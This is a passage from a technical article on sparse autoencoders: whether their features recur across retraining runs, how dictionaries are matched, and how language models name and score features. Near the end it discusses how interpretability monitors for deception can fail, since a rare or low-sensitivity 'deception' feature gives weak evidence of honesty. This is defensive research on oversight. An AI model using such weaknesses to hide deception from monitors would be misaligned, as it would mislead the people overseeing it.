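Hindupur and colleagues then built an SAE called SpaDE, which measures the distance from an input to a set of learned prototypes and lets the number of active atoms vary. Its best features scored 1 on both kinds of cluster. But SpaDE also relies on an assumption, that distance separates the concepts, and they warn that it can split a concept into special cases. They studied only concepts that exclude one another. They conclude that no SAE suits every arrangement of concepts. Ten TopK SAEs may therefore agree only because they share the same assumptions.

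### How broken assumptions show

Activations of real networks break most of the assumptions behind the uniqueness theorems, and each break leaves a different trace:

| Assumption | How activations break it | What the analyst sees |
|---|---|---|
| Each concept can be absent while the others vary | Some concepts occur only together with another | Atoms for combinations, and features with unexplained gaps |
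| Each concept is rare | Some vary on most inputs | Two atoms that point in opposite directions |
| Each concept is one direction | Some lie along a curve | A group of atoms, each active on a stretch of the curve |
| Reconstruction is almost exact | SAEs leave 15% to 24% of the squared length unexplained | Similar atoms in two runs, but different active sets |
| The encoder finds the best code | It scores all atoms in one pass | Extra passes lower the error |

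The percentages come from experiments by Nelson and colleagues. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, explains the first two rows. He studies dictionary learning with an L1 penalty and non-negative coefficients, without the limits of a particular encoder, and asks which features can remain at an optimum. For two features whose atoms have cosine similarity c, his condition amounts to a requirement on the inputs where the first feature is off. Across those inputs, the second feature's activation divided by its overall average must have a minimum of at most 1 − c and a maximum of at least 1 − c.

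Unrelated concepts easily meet the condition. If the atoms for "dog" and "cat" are at right angles, the condition requires "cat" to be sometimes above and sometimes below its average among inputs without dogs. "Labrador" fails because every labrador is a dog, so "labrador" is 0 whenever "dog" is off. To meet the condition, 1 − c would have to be 0, which would make the two atoms identical.

The penalty is the reason. Suppose a labrador adds one unit along a "dog" direction and one along a "labrador" direction at right angles to it. Coding it with two atoms incurs a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2, while a single atom halfway between the two directions rebuilds the same vector with a penalty of 1.41. Once that atom exists, the "dog" atom stays off for labradors and in effect means "dogs other than labradors". Interpretability researchers call this feature absorption. In one known case, a feature for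 words that start with S is inactive on the word "short". In a related effect called feature splitting, a single "base64" feature in a small SAE is replaced by separate features for digits, letters and ASCII text in a larger one. Neither effect is evidence that the network lacks the general concept. An analyst who names the leftover feature "dog" will wrongly expect it to be active on labradors.

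A concept missing from the dictionary can distort the dictionary's features. If an SAE has a "dog" atom but none for labradors, the optimal "dog" atom tilts towards the labrador direction, even if the two concepts' directions are at right angles in the network. A missing concept that varies widely while each atom is off can stay in the reconstruction error without distorting the atoms, so the error may contain concepts that nobody will think to name.

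Dense concepts produce pairs of opposite atoms. Dorrell solved the case of a single varying quantity and found that, with a small penalty, the optimal SAE uses one atom if the quantity is at its minimum on more than half of the inputs, and two opposite atoms otherwise. Sun and colleagues had earlier observed such pairs in the language model Gemma 2, and found that they disappeared when coefficients could be negative. Two features named "formal" and "informal" may therefore be a single scale, represented as two features because the coefficients can't be negative.

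Widening the dictionary doesn't lead to a final list of features. If a vector needs two different atoms, adding an atom that points in the same direction as the vector always lowers the penalty, as with the labrador. Given enough atoms, the optimum assigns one to every distinct direction in the data, apart from points so close to the offset b that they need none. So the number of features depends on the width and penalty the researcher chose, much as the number of clusters depended on the assumed shape of a cluster.

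Curved concepts bring back the problem of rotation. Hindupur and colleagues cite evidence that language models represent the days of the week on a circle in a plane. According to *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), SAEs capture such a shape with a group of atoms whose span contains it. Four atoms with non-negative activations, one in each direction along the plane's two axes, can reconstruct the whole circle. With Monday at (1, 0), Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78) and uses two of the atoms. Four atoms rotated by 10° would reconstruct every day just as well. It is therefore fair to name the group "day of the week", but not to name any one of its atoms "Tuesday".

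Dorrell's condition can also serve as a test. He applied it to an SAE trained on web text from a middle layer of the small language model GPT-2, and found no violations among 14 million pairs of features. This is evidence that training had come close to an optimum, not that the features match concepts, since an optimal dictionary would pass even if it had absorbed half of the concepts. When he ran the same SAE on other data, English Wikipedia produced no violating pairs, but French and German Wikipedia and computer code did, as did activations from other layers of GPT-2. One feature that responds to French loan words in English text was active across much of French Wikipedia, including whenever a grammatical feature for "as" or "like" was active. The label "French loan word" therefore describes that feature well on the SAE's training text but poorly on French text.

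## Retraining to see which dictionary features come back

SAEs trained on real activations don't meet the conditions of the uniqueness theorems, mainly because their reconstruction errors are too large. Analysts therefore have to test whether a feature comes back. They retrain the SAE with one thing changed, such as the seed, the number of atoms or the dataset, and look for the old atoms in the new dictionary. If the atom named "plural nouns" has no counterpart there, the name may describe an accident of the first run.

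### Matching two dictionaries

Two runs return their atoms in different orders, just as two clusterings number their components differently, so the analyst has to pair the atoms before comparing them:

1. Compute the cosine similarity between each atom of one dictionary and each atom of the other.
2. Find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for such assignment problems, does this.
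3. Report how closely the paired atoms agree.

Suppose that two runs, A and B, have three atoms each, with these cosines:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| A2 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| A3 | 0.05 | 0.72 | 0.30 |

A1 belongs with B1, but A2 and A3 both resemble B2 most. If A2 gets B2, A3 has to take B3, and the total is 0.95 + 0.60 + 0.30 = 1.85. If A3 gets B2, the total is 0.95 + 0.55 + 0.72 = 2.22, which is the best of the six possible pairings. There are several ways to turn this into a single figure:

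| Measure | How to compute it | Result here |
|---|---|---|
| Mean matched cosine | Average over the best one-to-one pairing | 0.74 |
| Mean maximum cosine | Average every atom's highest cosine, even if two atoms choose the same partner | 0.75 |
| Fraction paired | Count the atoms whose highest cosine exceeds 0.7 | 67% |
| Shared features | Count the pairs that exceed 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder, with the same pairing in both | At most 67% |

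*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports the last three measures side by side. It excludes atoms that collapsed during training, which can make the percentages higher than they would be over the whole dictionary.

The threshold of 0.7 is a convention. EleutherAI, a research group that ran an early version of this experiment, chose it because it excluded over 99% of the atoms for which the encoder and the decoder gave different partners. It is far above chance, as two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04. But it corresponds to an angle of 46°, so atoms rotated by 45° still count as matches. Suppose one run returns the atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the other returns (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. Every atom has a partner with a cosine of 0.71, so by this rule the runs share all their features, even though these same two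 solutions led one analyst to "verbal ability" and the other to "general ability".

Matching large dictionaries also takes a lot of computation. Comparing two dictionaries of 131,000 atoms each involves about 17 billion cosines, and EleutherAI's software needed eight hours and more than 300 gigabytes of memory to find the best pairing.

### Thirty percent and 0.80

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained TopK SAEs on the same text in the same order, so that only the starting weights differed. They used the strictest of the four measures. Two SAEs with 32,768 atoms shared 42% of their features on the small language model Pythia-160M, and two with 131,072 atoms shared 30% on the much larger Llama 3.1 8B. They concluded that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up activation space rather than a list of the features that the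 network really uses.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) considered this too pessimistic in *Position*. They reported an agreement of 0.80 for TopK SAEs and urged researchers to make consistency between runs a standard requirement. They measured agreement as the mean cosine between matched atoms, ignoring the sign, so an "honesty" atom in one run could match a "dishonesty" atom in the other.

| | Paulo and Belrose | Song and colleagues |
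|---|---|---|
| Headline result | 30% | 0.80 |
| What it measures | Share of features that pass the threshold in encoder and decoder | Average cosine of all paired atoms |
| Network | Llama 3.1 8B | Pythia-160M |
| Number of atoms | 131,072 | 16,384 |
| Activations | Output of a feedforward layer | Residual stream, the running sum of the layers' outputs |

A single pair of dictionaries could almost produce both numbers. If 30% of the atoms matched perfectly and the rest fell just short of 0.7, the mean cosine would be 0.79. In the three-atom example, raising A2's match from 0.55 to 0.69 would lift the mean from 0.74 to 0.79 but leave the share of matched atoms at two thirds.

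But real cosines don't bunch below the threshold like that. On Pythia, Paulo and Belrose found two distinct groups of pairs, close matches and weak ones. The average similarity was 0.72 where the encoder and decoder gave the same partner and 0.33 where they gave different ones. In Song and colleagues' dictionaries, 83% of the pairs had a cosine above 0.58. So their SAEs probably did match more closely, and the choice of measure explains only part of the gap. Dictionary size explains another part, because Paulo and Belrose found that the overlap falls as the number of atoms grows.

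Song and colleagues also tried a range of settings for each type of SAE and kept the settings that gave the highest agreement over three runs. This is a fair way to show what careful training can achieve, but an SAE that was downloaded or tuned for low reconstruction error may be less stable.

The studies also disagree about which SAE architecture is more stable. On GPT-2, Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. On Pythia, Song and colleagues found TopK and BatchTopK the most stable. BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that spreads the budget of active atoms over a batch of inputs. Their standard ReLU SAEs had many rarely active atoms that matched poorly and lowered the average. (Song and colleagues attribute the 30% figure to standard SAEs, but Paulo and Belrose obtained it with TopK.) Since the networks, measures and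 tuning all differed, neither ranking can be relied on for a new network.

### Which features fail to return

In both studies, features that are active more often tend to be more stable. Song and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.51 for features active on fewer than 2.4 in a million tokens, 0.84 for the large middle group, and 0.96 for the few active on more than 26,700 in a million. Paulo and Belrose saw the same tendency, but many of their unmatched features were active more often than the features that appeared in every run.

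Song and colleagues reproduced the effect in synthetic data. They made 800 true features in ten groups of 80, with some groups much more common than others, and trained an SAE with only 80 atoms. The number of atoms a group got rose with about the 1.4th power of its frequency, so a group twice as common got 2.6 times as many. By this formula, the most common group gets about 38 atoms and the rarest gets between one and two. Most rare features have no atom of their own, and which of them gets one can depend on the seed. This makes it harder to find a rare but important feature, such as one for deliberate deception.

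A feature can have a convincing name and still not come back when the dictionary is retrained. Paulo and Belrose had a language model write a description of each feature, then use it to pick out the texts on which the feature was active. The average score was 0.72, where guessing would give 0.5. Features that appeared in more runs scored higher on average, but some that appeared in only one run also scored very well. One of these was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and scored 0.87. Its assigned partner in the other run had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and a vague description about characters inside longer, often non-English words.

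Training more SAEs finds counterparts for some of the unmatched features, but slowly. With nine seeds, about 35% of the features in a given SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Paulo and Belrose got the best fit by assuming that this share levels off above zero as seeds are added, so some features might never recur however many SAEs one trains.

If a feature doesn't reappear after retraining, the new SAE may not represent that part of activation space, or it may describe the same part with different atoms. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) separates these cases. It defines a feature's stability as its probability of reappearing in an independently trained SAE, and reports that runs can recover the same subspace without recovering the same features in it. An analyst can then name the group of atoms but not its individual members, as with the circle of weekdays.

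Runs also have to be independent for a match to count as evidence. Paulo and Belrose learned from researchers at Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, started from the same seed. An earlier study had matched Gemma Scope features between neighbouring layers of the model, and Paulo and Belrose suspect that its good results depended on the shared seed.

### Splitting, absorption and stitching

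Changing the size of the dictionary alters the features more systematically than changing the seed. Larger dictionaries produce more feature splitting and absorption. An L1 penalty encourages both, as in the labrador example, and Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *C2R* that a TopK budget does too. Coding algebra as "mathematics" plus "algebra" uses two of the k places, while a single combined atom uses one and frees the other.

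Splitting can also cause false matches. For example, one dictionary may have an atom for "mathematics" and another an atom for algebra, which combines the "mathematics" direction with an equally strong, orthogonal direction specific to algebra. The two atoms then have a cosine similarity of 0.71, so a threshold of 0.7 would count them as the same feature, although the first is active on all of mathematics and the second only on algebra.

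In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether SAEs find a canonical set of features, meaning one that is unique, complete and atomic (its features cannot be broken into simpler ones). They trained eight SAEs on GPT-2 Small, each with between 768 and 98,304 features. Features were quite stable across SAEs of the same size, and 94% had a counterpart in another such SAE with a cosine similarity above 0.7.

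One test of completeness, called stitching, moves features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If adding a feature lowers the smaller SAE's error, the feature contributes something new. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already had that information and now counts it twice, so the new feature should replace old ones. The new feature's highest cosine similarity with any feature in the smaller SAE predicted fairly well which would happen, with the dividing line set at 0.7.

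In the SAE with 1,536 atoms, 657 features fell below this threshold when compared with the 768-atom SAE. Adding them all to the smaller SAE cut its error by almost 10%. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure". Its nearest neighbours in the smaller SAE have cosines of only about 0.3 with it, and the smaller SAE's error rises from 2.70 to 3.29 when the feature is active. The smaller dictionary was therefore incomplete, not just coarser. On Gemma 2 2B the threshold had to be 0.4, so what a given cosine means depends on the network.

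To test whether features are indivisible, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the atoms of the first, treating each of the 49,152 atoms as a data point. This meta-SAE had 2,304 atoms and used about four of them to rebuild each original atom. It broke an "Albert Einstein" feature into parts for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A language model that was given descriptions of the parts picked the original feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

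This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the four wrong options were random features, and the single clue "science" would often be enough to pick out Einstein. The meta-SAE also explained only 55% of the variance in the atoms it decomposed, and the rest could include whatever is specific to Einstein. Still, its own atoms resembled those of ordinary SAEs of a similar size, which supports the view that large SAEs combine features that small ones keep apart.

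Leask and colleagues illustrate the reason with coloured shapes. Three colours and three shapes can be described with six features, two of which are active for each picture. A larger SAE can have nine features, such as "blue square", and use only one at a time. This code is sparser, but the nine features are less basic than the six. The researchers conclude that no dictionary size is the right one, and advise choosing a size to suit the task.

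### The case for a growing list

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that a fixed list of atomic features could produce all these observations. They assume that every activation vector is exactly Az, where A holds M atoms and z has at most K positive entries and no negative ones. They also assume that Az is never too much shorter than z (the lower half of the restricted isometry property).

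Their uniqueness theorem compares this dictionary with rivals of any size, whereas Hillar and Sommer's compares only dictionaries with the same number of atoms and the same sparsity. Suppose that every combination of K atoms occurs, in amounts that vary freely. Then:

- No rival can rebuild every vector using fewer than K atoms per input.
- A rival with fewer than M atoms in total must use at least 2K of them on some input.
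- A rival with M atoms and at most K per input is the same dictionary in a different order.

Peng and colleagues compare a dictionary of atoms to a vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day might coin the word "sidewalktree". But to describe a tree on its own, they would need a second word that takes the sidewalk away, so they might as well have had "tree" and "sidewalk" from the start.

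The theorem doesn't apply to the blue squares because they don't meet its richness condition. No picture is both blue and red, and if every blue square is equally blue and equally square, the amounts of blueness and squareness never vary among them. One direction then describes all blue squares exactly. If some were pale blue and others had rounded corners, a single direction would no longer be enough. The dispute therefore depends partly on whether concepts in a real network vary independently in strength, which neither study measured.

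The theorem describes dictionaries that rebuild everything, but real SAEs are too small for that. Peng and colleagues' recovery principle is about what a small one learns. Let pᵢ be the probability that atom i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these probabilities over all but the m most common atoms. An SAE with m atoms, the right sparsity K and nearly the lowest possible error then recovers every atom for which

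pᵢ ≥ C · T(m),

where C doesn't depend on m. As m grows, T(m) shrinks, so the SAE recovers a longer and longer list that starts with the most common atoms.

The theory guarantees recovery for only a few features. If the probabilities fall off as 1/i², T(m) is roughly proportional to 1/m, and the condition holds for i up to √(m/C). Even with C = 1, an SAE with 4,096 atoms would be guaranteed to recover only 64 of them. The researchers recovered far more in simulations and think the bound can be improved. For now, the theory predicts that many features should persist but doesn't predict how many.

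The recovery principle also requires that each atom sometimes occurs without each of the others, which fails for "labrador" and "dog". Peng and colleagues handle such hierarchies with an identity. If the child's amount z_c is positive only when the parent's amount z_p is, then for any number λ

z_p a_p + z_c a_c = (z_p + λz_c) a_p + z_c (a_c − λa_p).

Let "dog" be (1, 0) and "labrador" be (0, 1), so that a labrador with one unit of each is (1, 1). With λ = 2, the "labrador" direction becomes (−2, 1), and the same vector is three units of "dog" plus one unit of the new "labrador". Both versions of "labrador" are active on exactly the same inputs, but the cosine between their directions is 0.45, so comparing atoms would count them as different features. A name that describes when the feature is active would fit both versions, even though they point in different directions.

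With λ = −1, the identity produces absorption. The "dog" amount becomes 1 − 1 = 0 and the "labrador" atom becomes (1, 1). Peng and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the child's amount is sometimes larger than the parent's, which would make the new "dog" amount negative. Under this and similar assumptions, they prove that a large enough SAE has separate features for parent and children. (AI produced the final proofs, after the researchers had proved restricted versions, and Lean verifications accompany them.)

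### Three tests of the theory

The researchers trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 atoms on two embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, which turn a whole text into a single vector. They raised k from 32 in the smallest SAEs to 128 in the largest.

Their first prediction was that many features of a small SAE should have a match in every larger one. At 4,096 atoms, 72.6% of the Gemini directions and 69.4% of the Nemotron directions did, with a threshold of 0.7. When Peng and colleagues compared when the features were active instead of their directions, the shares were 59.7% and 66.4%. They also checked three sizes of the Gemini SAE against a new seed and against an SAE of the same size with k = 128:

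| Atoms | Match with a new seed | Match with k = 128 | Match in every larger SAE | Number that match in every larger SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 76.0% | 59.2% | 303 |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.0% | 72.6% | 2,974 |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 50.3% | 48.5% | 15,881 |

These results agree with Paulo and Belrose's more than the conclusions suggest. At 32,768 atoms, 54.5% of directions return with a new seed, compared with 42% on Pythia under a stricter rule. The share falls with dictionary size in both studies, but Peng and colleagues emphasise that the number of persistent features rises from 303 to 15,881. For someone naming a single feature, the share matters more, and at this size the feature has only slightly better than even odds of returning. Checking how often the feature is active gives a better estimate, since common features were much more likely to persist.

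The second prediction was that SAEs trained on different datasets would share the features common in both. With 16,384 atoms, 26% to 59% of directions matched across datasets, compared with at most 15% for principal components. One of the five datasets contained the other four, so some pairs had texts in common. Principal components are also an easy baseline to beat, because components with nearly equal variance can rotate freely. But even SAEs trained on separate datasets shared many directions, which is good evidence that these features don't depend on one collection of texts.

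For the third prediction, Peng and colleagues used hierarchies with known answers: the first letters of words, cities with their countries and continents, and the classification of species. At every level, the best single feature was on average most accurate in one of the two largest SAEs. The feature for words that start with "a" shows how a parent can disappear and return. The table gives the share of words with each two-letter beginning on which it was active:

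| Atoms | k | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

Peng and colleagues explain this by the number of atoms an SAE can use for a family such as "pet", "dog" and "cat". With one atom, it learns a blend that is active on all pets. With two, it does best with "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so no single atom is active on all pets. With three, it can learn "pet", "dog" and "cat" separately. They call the blends molecules. On this account, Leask and colleagues could break up "Einstein" because their SAE had too few atoms or too strong a sparsity penalty.

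In the third test's main experiment, k and the number of atoms rose together. When a control experiment gave the smaller SAEs k = 128 too, the dip disappeared. The parent had therefore vanished mainly because too few atoms could be active at once, not because the dictionary was too small. Enlarging an SAE without raising k probably won't bring the lost parents back.

Theory and practice also match least well on sparsity, because the recovery principle requires an SAE whose k matches the true K, which nobody knows. In the first of the two tables, changing k at a fixed size altered more directions than changing the seed did. In Peng and colleagues' simulations, recovery still worked with some error in k, and they cite an earlier suggestion by Chanin and colleagues to tune k so that the learned directions are nearly at right angles to each other. In the Gemini SAEs, the median cosine between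 features for different word beginnings fell from 0.144 at 32,768 atoms to 0.008 at 131,072.

The number of matching features also depends on the threshold. When Peng and colleagues compared the largest Gemini and Nemotron SAEs by when their features were active, about 11,000 features matched at a correlation of 0.7 and 27,000 at 0.5. Finally, embedding models summarise whole texts, whereas most named features come from a language model's activations at each token. A vector for a whole text may have clearer topics and fewer traces of grammar or of the next word. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the theory on the residual stream next.

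### Training for agreement

The simplest way to make SAEs more consistent is to train them for longer. Paulo and Belrose saw agreement rise during training, as did Song and colleagues, and for BatchTopK it was still rising when training stopped. Song and colleagues also suggest using agreement to choose k. In their experiments, agreement was lower when k was too small or too large, whereas reconstruction error keeps falling as k grows, so it can't be used to choose it.

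Other methods change the training objective. Song and colleagues describe Mutual Feature Regularization, which trains several SAEs together and encourages them to learn similar features, and Archetypal SAEs, which restrict where atoms can lie. They object that the first treats the symptom rather than the cause, and that the second may limit what an SAE can represent. SAEs trained together to learn similar features are also not independent, so a match between them can't show that a feature would come back in a separate run.

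Wang and colleagues aim to give the atoms a fixed order. Their Ordered SAE builds on the Matryoshka SAE, which trains a small group of atoms to reconstruct the activations as well as it can, then a larger group that includes the first, and so on. The Ordered SAE grows the group one atom at a time, which pushes the most useful atoms to the front. On Gemma 2 2B, with 4,096 atoms, it was less stable overall than the Matryoshka SAEs, but more stable for roughly the first thousand atoms or more. It also reconstructed the activations slightly less accurately, so the researchers compared versions with similar errors.

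Jin and colleagues penalise splitting and absorption directly. For each atom, they find the most similar other atom, take the norm of each one's activations over a batch of inputs, and add the two norms. Suppose a concept has strength 1 on 100 inputs. A single feature covering all of them has a norm of √100 = 10, but two features covering 50 each have a total of 2 × √50 ≈ 14.1, so the penalty favours the single feature. The penalty grows with the cosine between the atoms, to avoid merging unrelated concepts. On Gemma 2 2B, the penalty reduced splitting and absorption without raising the reconstruction error. Matryoshka SAEs reduced both further but had a higher reconstruction error.

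Jin and colleagues use "consistency" to mean that the same feature represents a concept on every input. They repeated the training with five seeds and found that the improvement held each time, but didn't report whether the five SAEs contained the same features. A more consistent feature is easier to name, but it could still differ from run to run.

### Runs that agree on a wrong answer

Song and colleagues present agreement between runs as a practical stand-in for recovery of the true features. In their simplest synthetic test the two rose together, reaching about 0.97 for TopK SAEs with as many atoms as true features. With 160 atoms for 80 true features, recovery was 0.95 but agreement was only 0.77. They explain that several atoms can match one true feature well, and different runs end up with different atoms. The way the scores are calculated also widens the gap, because recovery uses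 only the best 80 atoms while agreement averages all 160.

In those tests agreement was at or below recovery, so Song and colleagues treat it as a practical lower bound. Wang and colleagues' synthetic data provide a counterexample. They drew 100 true atoms in 80 dimensions, made some much more common than others, and trained ten SAEs of each type:

| | Agreement between runs | Recovery of the true atoms |
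|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Ordered SAE | 0.66 | 0.81 |

If two atoms each have a cosine of 0.81 with the truth and their errors are independent, the cosine between them should be about 0.81² = 0.66, which is what the Ordered SAEs gave. The same rough calculation predicts 0.48² = 0.23 for the standard SAEs, but their actual agreement was 0.57, so different runs must have made many of the same mistakes. The calculation treats all atoms alike, but even if some were perfect and the rest useless, we would expect agreement of at most 0.48 if the errors were independent. An analyst who had only the first column would have found the two methods fairly similar.

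Shared mistakes are especially likely in small dictionaries, because blending related concepts lowers the error with any seed. The Gemini SAE with 4,096 atoms, in which 87% of directions returned with a new seed, has a feature that is active on texts about mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. The SAE with 131,072 atoms has separate features for each. An analyst who saw mostly mathematical examples might name the blend "mathematical transformation", and retraining at the same size could return it and seem to confirm the name.

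## Writing a name and scoring it

A feature that reappears after retraining still has to be named. Nobody has time to read the inputs that activate millions of features, so language models now write most names and test them.

### From examples to a name

Most naming pipelines have four steps:

1. Run the network on a large collection of text and record where each feature fires, meaning where its activation is above zero.
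2. Show a person or a language model (the explainer) some short passages on which the feature fires, with the firing tokens marked.
3. Ask for a short description of what the passages share.
4. Give only the description to a language model (the scorer) and test how well it predicts where the feature fires in new text.

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) introduced the method in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They applied it to single neurons of GPT-2 XL, with GPT-4 as both explainer and scorer, and published names for all 307,200 neurons. Each score was based on the correlation between predicted and actual activations, with 1 being perfect. Most names scored poorly, but more than 1,000 scored at least 0.8. This correlation was the main evidence for the names, and OpenAI warned that it might not hold on unusual text. OpenAI also warned that the names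 don't cover a neuron's effects. For example, a neuron that is active on periods might prepare the network to capitalise the next word, or it might count sentences.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) gave more kinds of evidence for a few SAE features of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. They named one feature "Golden Gate Bridge" after the examples that activated it most strongly. Another model, Claude 3 Opus, rated how well the name fitted about 1,000 of the feature's activations, and gave the strong ones very high ratings. When the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its highest observed value, Sonnet began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

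Templeton and colleagues also used contrasting inputs to rule out rival names. One feature fired on a variable misspelt "rihgt" in a Python program, so it might have represented Python, typing errors or mistakes in code. It fired on similar bugs in C and Scheme, which ruled out "Python", but not on typing errors in English prose, which ruled out "typing errors". It also fired on division by zero. The researchers settled on "code error", and added that the feature might not cover every kind of error. Thurstone lacked this kind of evidence when choosing between "conservatism" and "religion". But inventing such inputs takes a person some thought, and the researchers picked features that were easy to interpret.

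Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, turned the method into open-source software. They ran 10 million tokens through a model and, for each feature, showed 40 passages of 32 tokens to Llama 3.1 70B. Writing the names cost about $200 per million features. In an SAE with 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, about 15% of the features never fired on the sample, so there were no passages to name them from.

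### What the scorer has to predict

Bills and colleagues scored names by simulation. The scorer uses the name to predict how strongly the feature fires on each token of a passage, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Predicting every token takes a lot of compute, so Paulo and colleagues introduced tests that take less, in which the scorer mostly makes yes-or-no predictions.

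In detection, the scorer gets whole passages and predicts which ones activate the feature. In fuzzing, it gets passages with some tokens marked and predicts whether the feature activates on those tokens. Using both tests can reveal why a name scores well. Suppose a feature fires on "the", but only in mathematical texts, and the explainer names it "the word *the*". The name scores well in fuzzing, because the correct marks are always on "the", but badly in detection, because most passages contain "the" whether or not they activate the feature.

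Intervention scoring tests the feature's effect on the model's output. The model writes some text normally and some with the feature amplified. The scorer reads each text and assigns a probability to the name. The score is the natural log of the probability after the amplified text divided by the probability after the normal text. If the probability of "reputation" rises from 0.001 to 0.01, the score is log 10 ≈ 2.3. A very strong intervention can make the model repeat a few words, which are easy to name, so scores are comparable only between interventions of equal strength.

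| Test | What the scorer does | Cost for 100,000 features | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts the activation on every token | $3,600 to $18,700 | 0.60 |
| Detection | Picks the passages that activate the feature | $588 | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | Checks whether the right tokens are marked | $676 | 0.69 |
| Surprisal | Checks whether the name makes a passage easier to predict | Not given | 0.34 |
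| Embedding | Compares the name and the passage as vectors | $50 | 0.32 |

Paulo and colleagues estimated the costs, with Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer for the first three tests. For the last column, people rated how well 81 names fitted a total of 700 passages. Fuzzing scores correlated best with these ratings, but the raters also judged one name at a time, so a high correlation doesn't show that a name fits only one feature.

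### How a poor name scores 93%

The outcome of a detection test depends heavily on which passages it includes. Suppose a feature fires on 1% of tokens. Its name is true of 5% of tokens and covers 90% of the firings. In a million tokens, the counts are:

| | Feature fires | Feature silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name true | 9,000 | 41,000 | 50,000 |
| Name false | 1,000 | 949,000 | 950,000 |
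| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

The name covers 9,000 of the feature's 10,000 firings, so its recall is 90%. The feature fires on 9,000 of the 50,000 tokens that fit the name, so the name's precision is 18%. An analyst who expects the feature to fire on every token that fits the name will be wrong about 82% of them.

A balanced detection test draws half its examples from tokens where the feature fires and half from tokens where it is silent. A scorer that applies the name perfectly gets 90% of the first half right and 95.9% (949,000/990,000) of the second, for an accuracy of 93%. The 41,000 false alarms barely lower the score because they are spread over 990,000 silent tokens. Simulation has the same weakness. If the scorer predicts 1 where the name is true and 0 elsewhere, and the feature's activation is also 0 or 1, the correlation is 0.39 on ordinary text but 0.86 on a balanced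 sample, a score that would put this name among OpenAI's best.

A narrower name that covers half of the firings and nothing else has 100% precision but only 75% accuracy in the balanced test. An explainer trying to maximise the score should therefore prefer the broad name. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) also observes that scoring depends disproportionately on recall, so broad names can score well even when they are inaccurate.

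Using silent tokens that fit the name would expose the problem. If all the silent examples were of this kind, the broad name's accuracy would fall from 93% to 45%. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) partly does this by adding passages on which the feature is silent but another feature with a similar atom fires. It also has two language models each score the names the other wrote.

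Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, measured precision and recall for actual names. They took 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose names had scored at least 0.8 in OpenAI's data. To measure precision, they had a language model write sentences containing things that fit each name. To measure recall, they searched a large corpus for text on which each neuron fired. Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. A neuron named "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday".

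They explain the gap with the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is named "years 2000 and 2001", so half of what the name covers is wrong. OpenAI's test used ten passages, five on which the neuron fired strongly and five chosen at random. If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random passages would show the error is about 0.5%.

Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as a firing, whereas OpenAI claimed only that high-scoring names account for most of a neuron's strongest activations. So the results partly reflect two interpretations of what a name means. A monitor that treats every firing as a sign of the concept needs the stricter one.

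### Features that stay silent

Templeton and colleagues use "sensitivity" to mean how reliably a feature fires on text that matches its name. The example called this quantity "precision" because it treated the name as a predictor of the feature, and the value was 18%. They found sensitivity difficult to measure at scale because it is hard to generate unbiased samples of text about a concept. As a basic check, they gave Sonnet the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature was the most active every time.

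In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested features without naming them. They had language models write new text with the same meaning as a feature's activating examples, then checked whether the feature fired on it. Many features that looked interpretable often failed to fire, and human reviewers confirmed that the new text resembled the old. Average sensitivity also fell as SAEs got wider, in all seven kinds of SAE they tried. Absorption may be one reason, since a "dog" feature that no longer fires on labradors will miss some texts about dogs. Or the feature may represent something more specific than readers notice in the examples.

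Low sensitivity is a serious problem for monitoring, whatever its cause. If a "deception" feature fires on only 18% of deceptive statements, its failure to fire is only weak evidence that the model is honest, even if every firing is correct.

### Names read off the strongest examples

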